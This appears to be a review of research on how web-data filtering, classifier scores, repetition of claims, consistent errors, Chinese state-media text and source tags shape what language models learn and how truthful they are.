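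*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints Llama's instructions, which give a page one point for basic information on an educational topic, even if it appears among advertisements. A page earns more points for suiting a school curriculum, for clear and coherent writing, and for resembling a textbook chapter with exercises. Material too advanced for schoolchildren counts against it, because Penedo and colleagues did not want the filter to favour research abstracts. The instructions include no criterion for factual accuracy. Llama may have marked down some obvious errors anyway, but a clear lesson with a wrong date in it could still score well.

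DCLM-Baseline's filter, like GPT-3's, selects pages that resemble chosen examples, but it uses different examples. Li and colleagues took about 200,000 positive examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers made for training chatbots, and from high-scoring posts on ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. Here the Reddit users were voting on explanations instead of links. The negative examples were a random sample of web pages that had passed simpler filters.

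The choice of examples made a large difference. Li and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the top tenth of pages as ranked by each of four classifiers. The table gives each model's average benchmark score and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where random guessing would score about 25%.

| Positive examples | Benchmark score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 | 29.2% |
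| Approximation of GPT-3's examples | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0% |

A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, which was cleaned with simple rules and no quality classifier, had a benchmark score of 36.9. Selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia, probably the most reputable large source on the web, therefore seems to have worked slightly worse than using no classifier. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality had limited value for choosing training data.

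FineWeb-Edu brought similar gains. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of unfiltered FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

It is unclear which dataset is better. When Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens from each, the DCLM-Baseline model scored 51% on MMLU and the FineWeb-Edu model 37%. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small open model, reports that after 350 billion tokens FineWeb-Edu led to better results on MMLU and DCLM-Baseline to better results on tests of common sense. The model's developers settled on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM-Baseline. FineWeb-Edu remains in use, for example in the training data of *EngGPT2* (2026).

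Penedo and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that removing duplicates can discard the better text. They first removed pages duplicated anywhere in the 96 snapshots, starting from the newest. This left about a tenth of the text in one 2013 snapshot, and a model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the text they had removed. The remaining pages held more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Pages that stay online for years, or that other sites copy, are apparently more useful on average than pages that vanish. The researchers therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot. A long-lived page can then appear in the training data dozens of times, which gives it extra weight.

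### Better test scores and fewer falsehoods

MMLU and ARC questions have correct answers, so a gain of 11 points on ARC is good evidence that a model recalls more school science. But the scores don't show whether the training text states more of the tested facts or contains fewer false statements that compete with them. Most exam questions also concern settled matters, so a model that repeats a popular myth gets a lower score only if a question covers that myth.

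Some of the gain probably comes from a change in subject matter. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education, history and culture than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, law, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers but worse at predicting general web text. Penedo and colleagues also chose the cutoff of 3 because it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge tests and on other benchmarks. A filter tuned this way can raise exam scores even if the share of true statements stays the same.

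In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) scored factual accuracy separately from other educational qualities. They had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of excerpts on six criteria, including accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, then trained a smaller model to predict its choices and used that model to score 322 million documents from a version of FineWeb-Edu. None of the six scores had a correlation above 0.33 with the original educational score. All the documents had already passed the FineWeb-Edu filter, which tends to weaken such correlations, but within that set the educational score predicts judged accuracy weakly at best.

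They also trained models with about 1 billion parameters on different selections of these documents. Plain FineWeb-Edu gave an average benchmark accuracy of 38.1%. Keeping only documents above the median for accuracy, engagement and structure raised it to 39.0%. The best result, 39.6%, came from a selection in which the researchers had mistakenly relaxed the cutoffs for accuracy and engagement and tightened the one for structure. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between 39.0% and 39.6% may be chance, but it gives no sign that stricter selection for accuracy is what raises benchmark scores. The documents' accuracy ratings are also only a language model's estimates, made without looking anything up.

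*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measured the accuracy of what models wrote, but after fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a much smaller dataset. One version of the training data contained only claims that outside documents supported. Another contained claims that the model's own internal signals marked as true. The second version included more claims that the documents did not support, yet the model trained on it wrote more accurate text. Pretraining may work differently, because models acquire most of their facts then. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more accurate training text always produces more accurate answers.

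Some discarded pages have some value too, because they contain claims that reputable sources also make. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected documents that the DCLM classifier scored low and looked for pairs that disagreed about a fact. They kept only disagreements in which independent, authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported both sides, which left 1,094 questions. One concerns Mother Teresa's date of birth, which one page gives as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. The strongest of 32 models, including Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave at least one of the supported answers about 98% of the time, but gave both only about half the time. The study doesn't show how accurate low-scoring pages are overall, since two conflicting answers usually can't both be true.

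### What a high score rewards

The usual explanation for classifiers such as DCLM's is that developers have too little excellent text to train on, so they look for web pages that resemble it. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They trained classifiers on several sets of high-quality examples, used each classifier to filter a large web corpus at varying levels of strictness, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results.

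Stricter filtering generally raised the models' scores on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC. If it did so by finding text like the examples, the models should also have become better at predicting the examples. With most sets of examples, they improved only up to a point and then got worse. With two of the sets, a model trained on strictly filtered text predicted the examples less well than one trained on the whole corpus. The one exception was a classifier that used the ARC-Easy questions as examples.

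The reason lies in how such a classifier calculates its score. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of good and ordinary documents gives document *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) / (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*)),

where *p*_good(*x*) is the probability of finding such a document among the good examples and *p*_web(*x*) is the probability of finding it on the ordinary web. The score therefore depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose that ordinary news prose makes up 10% of the good examples and also 10% of the web. It scores 0.5. If worked science problems make up 1% of the good examples but only 0.01% of the web, they score 0.99. A strict filter keeps the science problems and drops the news, even though news is ten times as common among the good examples.

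To check this explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues sorted one set of examples into ten groups by the classifier's score. As the filter became stricter, the trained models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top group was also closest to the ARC-Easy questions. In effect, the classifier filters its own examples, discarding those that look like ordinary web text.

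Web pages selected by a classifier can be better for training than the examples the classifier learned from. The researchers built a large "good" set from the fifth of the web corpus that most resembled OpenOrca, a collection of model-written answers to instructions. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the set as examples for a second classifier, and a model trained on the 1% of pages that classifier scored highest reached 53.8%.

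Nait Saada and colleagues concluded that filtering works mainly by removing bad text, and that a classifier's score should be seen only as a way to align training data with the tests developers use. They found that no single set of examples for training the classifier was best for every test. A classifier may also pick up an irrelevant feature of its examples. OpenOrca's documents are short, and the classifier trained on them gave higher scores to short web pages until the researchers made the negative examples equally short.

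They also proposed a stricter test of quality, in which a model trained on cleaner text should predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text does. This held when they made text dirtier by scrambling its word order. But when they ranked pages by a classifier's score, models trained on the highest-scoring pages did not generally predict lower-scoring pages better than models trained on those lower-scoring pages did. The scores seem to measure style or subject more than how clean the text is.

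### The same facts in an encyclopaedia's style

To test the effect of style alone, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia without adding or removing information. They then scored both versions of each document with three classifiers, the one behind FineWeb-Edu and two from Nvidia. The percentages in the table are for documents that originally scored 2 or less.

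| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, restyled | Share that reached 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives the FineWeb-Edu figure as about 7%, but in the body only the Mixtral classifier reaches 7%. The discrepancy is small. *EngGPT2* reports that the FineWeb-Edu cutoff removes about 92% of FineWeb, so even an extra 6% is a large addition to the roughly 8% it keeps.

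In one example, restyling raised the score of a review of a chocolate and rose tea from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would pass. The score of a blogger's invitation to write haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson on binary code, already educational, scored about the same after restyling (4.15, down from 4.17). The researchers also sampled 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas and found that restyling raised the average score in all of them.

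Part of the increase is intended, because the classifier's instructions reward clear organisation, and a tidy rewrite may be easier to learn from. The language model may also have changed some facts by accident, so the percentages are approximate. But a rewrite that keeps every claim is as accurate as the original, so a classifier that measured accuracy would give both the same score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that somebody with an agenda could use this weakness to get text into training data.

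They traced some of the problem to the language model whose ratings the classifier copies. Three master's students rated each of 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's original instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The gap is probably not typical of the web, because the researchers had picked the documents whose classifier score changed most after restyling. But Llama appears to give that kind of document higher scores than people do. Neither the students nor Llama was told to check facts, so the human ratings don't measure accuracy either.

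### Training on everything

If quality classifiers are so imperfect, developers might do better without them. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They compared the whole sample with five filtered versions of it:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Pages with at least two common English words | 50.4% |
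| Pages without much repetition | 45.3% |
| English pages | 28.2% |
| All of RefinedWeb's rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text as many times as was useful. They then measured the models' average loss on three other collections of text, one of which was FineWeb-Edu. A lower loss means better predictions. For the smallest model, unfiltered text never caught up with most of the filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text beat all five filtered versions after enough training, and the 1-billion-parameter model reached the lowest loss of all, 3.37.

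The unfiltered sample had an advantage in size, since DCLM-Baseline's filter kept only about 14 million of its tokens, which a model soon exhausts. But when Mohri and colleagues increased the filtered set to 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb's rules had kept, training on unfiltered text still worked better. They suggest that a large enough model can learn from useful text and junk separately, while in a small model the two compete for capacity.

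They also deliberately added junk documents. Those made of random letters did little lasting harm to larger models, and those with shuffled words eventually helped, even when there was several times as much shuffled text as real text. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that the two are connected.

These samples are tiny compared with real training data, and larger samples need much more computing before unfiltered text does better. Unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb's version after the 1-billion-parameter model had gone through the 670 million tokens about once. This took about three passes with 2 billion tokens and about ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to the 240 trillion tokens in Li and colleagues' full Common Crawl collection. They predicted that unfiltered text would overtake filtered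 text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing training runs.

That prediction extends the trend from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many. It also compares unfiltered text only with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, not with DCLM-Baseline. The researchers themselves expect filtering to remain important when less computing power is available. *TBDFiltering* (2026) supports this at an ordinary scale. Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random selection. Developers therefore still have good reason to filter, at least to save computing power.

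The result is also mainly about prediction loss. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filtering could make a model worse at predicting good text but better at answering questions, so loss may understate what a filter contributes. Yandex, a Russian technology company, reports in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) that loss on text held back from training was a poor guide to how models ranked on benchmarks. Mohri and colleagues also ran three easy benchmarks, and the results were much noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

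None of these measurements shows how removing the filter affects a model's false beliefs. A model can lower its loss by predicting a common error accurately. Mohri and colleagues expect repeated falsehoods to do harm, for example if a model reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen. They are most concerned about false text that looks identical to good text, but argue that Common Crawl doesn't contain much of it.

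Their evidence is a small count of web pages. For MMLU questions in four subjects, they searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the known answer. The table gives the average number of pages.

| Subject | Supporting | Refuting |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
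| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least 12 to 1, although most pages did neither. This is reassuring for exam questions, but the researchers looked for subjects with very rare keywords, and few people have a motive to spread wrong answers about medical genetics. The ratio could be much worse for diets, vaccines or elections. The pages also date from before 2023, when the web had less AI-written text.

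Mohri and colleagues provide a formula that shows when a filter would help. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the relevant training text gives the right answer, and that a large model reproduces that fraction as its probability of the right answer. Let *r* be the share of wrong texts that pass the filter divided by the share of right texts that pass. After filtering, the probability becomes

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

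With the astronomy figures, *p* is about 94%, and a filter that halves the relative weight of wrong texts (*r* = 0.5) raises it only to 97%. For a popular myth, *p* might be 40%, and the same filter would raise it to 57%, enough to change the most likely answer. A filter that passes right and wrong texts equally often (*r* = 1) leaves *p* at 40%, however much junk it removes. If the myth's supporters write clearer and more encyclopaedic pages, so that their texts pass twice as often (*r* = 2), filtering lowers *p* to 25%.

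None of these studies measured *r* for individual claims. The nearest evidence is from Gururangan and colleagues, whose rebuilt GPT-3 filter gave reliable and unreliable news almost the same scores. If the accuracy of articles follows the ratings of their outlets, *r* would be close to 1 for news. The restyling experiment suggests that FineWeb-Edu's classifier could move *r* in either direction, depending on which side of a dispute writes more like an encyclopaedia.

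## Training texts that contradict each other

In their formula, Mohri and colleagues assume that if a fraction *p* of the relevant texts gives the right answer, a large model will give that answer with probability *p*. Next-word training pushes models towards this behaviour, called frequency matching, when nothing in the texts marks one source as better than another. But a model can also learn patterns that connect different questions, and then the result depends on what the wrong texts have in common. In small experiments, models shifted somewhat towards the truth when the errors differed from each other, but usually not when a single error was repeated consistently. Governments that control their media produce large amounts of consistent text, and some of it is in the data that chatbots learn from.

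### Why training matches frequencies

In the earlier example of an inventor's birth year, the loss was lowest when the model's probabilities matched the proportions in the training text, whichever year was correct. Training therefore penalises a model for giving a correct minority answer more probability than its share of the text. Suppose 100 otherwise identical passages state when a bridge opened, and 40 give the correct year, 1932, while 60 give 1923. A model that matches this 40–60 split has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives the correct year a probability of 90% has an average loss of 1.42, because it gives a low probability to the year stated in most of the passages.

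A chatbot's answer also depends on how its software chooses from these probabilities. If it always picks the most probable year, it will give the wrong one every time. If the 60 wrong passages were instead split evenly among six different years, the model would still give 1932 a probability of 40%, but no wrong year would get more than 10%. The software would then pick the correct year, even though the training text would be no more accurate.

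### Frequent facts and common myths

Early evidence on frequency came from trivia questions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they would count documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

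To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, because both models did badly on them. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so rare facts were not simply harder.

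Kandpal and colleagues' counts also suggest that selecting sources by reputation has a limited effect. They ranked the questions by how many relevant documents each had in several corpora. The ranking in OpenWebText, which consists of pages linked from Reddit, correlated at 0.94 to 0.96 with those in three much larger corpora. Choosing pages by Reddit votes therefore hardly changes which of these facts are common and which are rare.

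How often a fact appears in training data still affects newer models' answers, though it doesn't explain everything. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models with prompts that contradicted what they had learned, for example by giving London as Poland's capital. Models tended to stick to the memorised answer more when they were larger or when the subject was common in training data, but model families differed considerably. A claim that is frequent in training may therefore be harder to correct later with a retrieved page. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of how a frequent association can prevail even when the prompt clearly supports a rarer one. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a model with 1 billion parameters through training. The model recalled frequent facts better, but it also forgot some very frequent ones and learned some that had appeared ten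 times or fewer.

Favoring frequent claims does the most harm when a popular belief is false. In 2022 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions on subjects where many people hold false beliefs, such as whether blood type influences personality. They found that language models repeated common human falsehoods. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on 164 of the questions. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers as truthful, and human judges rated 32% as truthful. Alpaca is far out of date, so these figures don't show how often current chatbots repeat the same myths.

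### Truthful personas

Joshi and colleagues found that correcting a model on some myths made it more truthful about others, which would not happen if it simply reproduced the most common answer to each question. They fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 20%, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of answers rated truthful rose from 39% to 74% with an automated judge and from 32% to 58% with human judges. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the automated figure to 10%, and fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary question-and-answer data brought no improvement.

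Joshi and colleagues suggest that truthful sources resemble each other. They may share a formal style, for example, and agree on certain facts. During pretraining, a model could learn to treat such sources as a group, which the paper calls a truthful "persona". Fine-tuning would then teach the model to write like that group on every subject, including those the fine-tuning data did not cover. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the simpler possibility that the model partly learned to contradict the question, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer.

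To test the explanation more directly, the researchers trained tiny models on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, and each equation began with the name of the "agent" that had produced it. In one version, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In another version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent was truthful in general. In the first version, the researchers could build a detector that predicted from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be true, even for operators they had not used to build the detector. This was harder in the second version.

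So a model can learn that some sources are generally truthful without anyone labelling them, but only if those sources have something recognisable in common. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the persona represents truth itself or only surface features that usually go with it. If it represents only those features, the model would be more likely to treat an unreliable site as truthful if the site writes like a news agency. Other researchers have tried to help models by adding explicit source labels to the training text.

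### Random errors and one consistent error

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, kept style and frequency equal and varied only the kind of error. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random. The expression 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, for example, simplifies to 2*x* + 15, but a wrong solution might end in 2*x* + 11. In other corpora one false rule applied to every problem of a given type. A rule that expands *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c* would always turn this expression into 2*x* + 5.

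Researchers usually test whether a model prefers correct answers by comparing the probability it gives the correct answer with the probability it gives one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this pairwise test is misleading when errors can take several forms. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives 50% to the correct answer and about 4% to each wrong one. The correct answer is more probable than any single wrong answer, although the model gives correct and wrong solutions the same total probability.

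His alternative, the aggregate share, counts all the wrong answers together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong answer) over all possible wrong answers).

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, no matter how many forms the errors can take. The table compares the two measures.

| Parameters | Random errors, pairwise wins | Random errors, aggregate share | One false rule, aggregate share |
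|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the pairwise test suggests a strong preference for correct solutions at every model size. The aggregate share shows only a modest preference, and only at 86 million parameters. A differently built corpus gave almost the same share at that size, 59.4%. The very low shares for the smallest models are partly due to a flaw in the measure, because these models assign a lot of probability to answers that were not in their training data. In a similar test, the smallest model scored only 64% even when trained only on correct solutions, while the largest scored 99.7%.

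With one false rule, models of every size were no more likely to give true solutions higher probability than false ones. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter, and models give shorter strings more probability. Among problems whose solutions had equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3%. The kind of error also affected the solutions the models wrote. On new problems, the 86-million-parameter model trained with random errors got 53% right, and the one trained with a false rule got 36%.

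Krestnikov then changed the proportions. When there were four different random errors for each correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct answer a share of 20%, but the largest model gave it 36%. When the error was consistent, the smallest model preferred the false solution more often than its share of the texts. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the texts followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. The pairwise test is fair here because there is only one wrong answer. Sampling weights change the proportions of correct and false texts, so they matter a great deal when an error is consistent.

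The paper's title refers to the idea that models prefer true statements because a single set of correct rules is easier to compress than many unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov no longer presents this as an established mechanism. An earlier version relied on an experiment in which adding a second false rule raised the pairwise result from 47% to 79%. He withdrew the argument because the aggregate share in the same models barely changed (47.9% to 47.8%).

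### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment used larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters). Each problem had a fixed list of about 17 possible wrong answers, and Krestnikov varied the rule for choosing among them. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. When the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern the models could learn, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. Rules based on two or three digits were harder to learn and gave shares just below 50%.

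At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer used in the corpus. Its overall share was below 50% because the model also put probability on the other wrong answers on the list, so the low share does not mean that the models came to prefer the false answers. The saved results don't show whether the model moved towards the false system or just became less sure of its arithmetic.

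One consistent error added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. With this error, the correct answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the result. A consistent error therefore does not always survive training, although it did under every other single rule he tried.

Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics. Correct solutions to different problems follow the same rules, so learning one helps with the next. Learning one person's birth date doesn't help a model learn another's, so random errors about isolated facts may be harder to reject. Krestnikov ran one test on Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on. Models trained on equal amounts of original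 and altered text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not reject consistent falsehoods there either.

### Chinese state media in training data

State propaganda is a real example of consistent text with official backing. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call state-coordinated media in China. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in a state-coordinated article.

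About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. This is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's site, or 12 times if text copied from Wikipedia is also counted, which is a fairer comparison. Between 3% and 24% of documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions matched, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

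Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had presumably copied the wording, directly or through other sites. A developer who gave official sites less weight or blocked them would therefore miss most of this text. Duplicates had already been removed from CulturaX, but a page that reuses several paragraphs of a scripted article doesn't count as a duplicate.

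Measuring by site gives a lower figure for Chinese. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb datasets for pages from state media outlets, defined broadly to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These outlets supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages but far more in some languages with little text online, including 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. About 60% of those pages came from outlets under government editorial control.

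State media make up a small and shrinking part of the English data, 0.19% in 2025. Within that part, the proportion from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It rose sharply after 2024, mainly because independent publishers blocked crawlers and most controlled outlets did not. These percentages are based on applying 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count the US government's international broadcasters as controlled. With labels from 2022, the proportion rises from 33% to 82%. Giving a reputable source more weight doesn't help if it blocks crawlers, because its text is missing from the crawl.

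### From training text to answers

Developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state-coordinated text in the models' output. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, the first half of each of 1,000 phrases typical of this text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers' later test of newer models, found higher rates, but those models also received clearer instructions to continue the text.

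To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, one on other articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and one on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all three the same fine-tuning in English, and GPT-4o judged whether their answers to 144 questions were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

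All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democracy, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still called it an autocracy.

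The experiment probably exaggerates how much this text affects a commercial model. The scripted articles came at the end of Llama's pretraining, and text from late in training has a stronger influence on a model, as the researchers caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The experiment still shows that a fairly small amount of consistent text can change a model's political answers.

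If commercial models have learned from such text, they should speak more favourably of China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that the nine people comparing them could not tell which language each came from. These raters chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for questions that were not about China. When AI models judged the answers, three other models showed the same tendency, and it was stronger in the larger model from each company (84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus).

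The researchers then compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models' answers were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. Where it was freest, the answers differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, so it does not just reflect a more positive tone in some languages.

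The pattern has persisted in newer models. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the study's companion website, repeats the comparison with models that include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Countries with less press freedom again had more favourable answers in their own language. This version left out questions that a model refused to answer. That matters little for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5%, but more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused about a third.

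### Official standing, repetition and consistency

State-coordinated text has official standing, but there is little evidence that models respond to that standing. Most of the matching documents in CulturaX were not on official sites. In the Llama experiment, scripted articles had more effect than other articles from state-controlled media, even though both came from officially backed outlets and the model saw the same number of each. This may be because the scripted articles were more uniform in wording, as in Krestnikov's experiments with a single false rule, or because they praised the government more. Waight and colleagues did not vary uniformity and praise separately.

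The causes are even harder to separate for commercial models. The Chinese state adds favourable text through scripted news and removes critical text through censorship, and either would raise the proportion of favourable text that a model learns from. People who write in Chinese may also view China's government more favourably for other reasons. Developers may adjust political answers after pretraining, perhaps more thoroughly in English. The researchers argue that media control best explains their results taken together, but acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations.

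The study also measured how favourable the answers were, not how accurate, and a favourable statement about a government can be true. It therefore shows that control of the media can shift a model's political stance, but it doesn't show how many false claims the model repeats as a result. State-linked sites can also reach chatbots through web search, where individual claims are easier to check.

The same process may spread accurate information. In a smaller study of public health communication, Waight and colleagues examined 41 vaccination schedules from around the world and concluded that institutions other than state media can also influence models. A country's official schedule is normally the correct guide to when children there should be vaccinated, so official repetition of it would make a model more accurate.

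## Labelling training texts with their source

Joshi and colleagues' tiny models could learn which agents were truthful because every equation was labelled with its agent's name. In ordinary pretraining, developers usually include the text of a web page but not its address. If every document had a source label, a model might learn how accurate each source has been and rely more on new claims from the accurate ones. Small experiments show that models can do something like this. Labels can also make pretraining more efficient, but it is much less clear that they make a model more accurate.

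### Learning which tag to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training can teach a model which source to rely on. They took 4,000 famous people, replaced most of their names with random aliases such as "xyz", and prepared six questions about each person, on subjects such as occupation and nationality. They also wrote "definitions" that linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with a tag, a random string of six characters that stood for a source, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Because the tags were random, the model could judge them only by what it saw in training.

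The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, the model saw definitions and question–answer pairs as separate documents. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a reliable definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". An unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates, while the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom. The model could therefore predict the answers better by using the reliable definitions and ignoring the unreliable ones.

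In the second stage, the model saw only new definitions, which linked new aliases to new people. A definition with one tag might link an alias to Darwin, and a definition with the other tag might link another alias to Marie Curie. The researchers then asked the model about these aliases. This time, definitions with either tag were correct, so a model that treated the tags alike would have answered questions about both groups of aliases equally well.

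The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it held up across 20 repetitions with different tags and aliases. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so better memorisation of one kind doesn't explain the difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning. "Meta-learning" means learning how to learn, and it was implicit because nobody designed the training to produce it. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

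The two-stage experiment is better evidence that a model can learn to discount an unreliable source than that it learns to favour a reliable source over an unfamiliar one. The second stage also included a new tag for comparison. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable one, a result they could not explain. When they combined both stages into a single round of training, the model did better with the reliable tag.

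Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so the researchers also varied how well the tags predicted consistency. When half of the definitions with each tag were correct, the model ignored the tags. It relied on them more as the gap in their reliability grew. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad one 5%, the tag mattered more than the evidence about a particular definition, which suggests that a source's strong reputation can outweigh evidence that it is wrong. The model absorbed the good tag's wrong definitions more than the bad tag's correct ones, even though its training data included answers that contradicted those wrong definitions and supported the correct ones.

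The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters, and it was stronger in larger ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had expected this, because the model must already have learned, for instance, that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. They also found the effect in models from three other families, including Llama 2 7B. A weak version appeared in a tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, so the effect doesn't depend on having learned many facts about people.

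### How training could produce the difference

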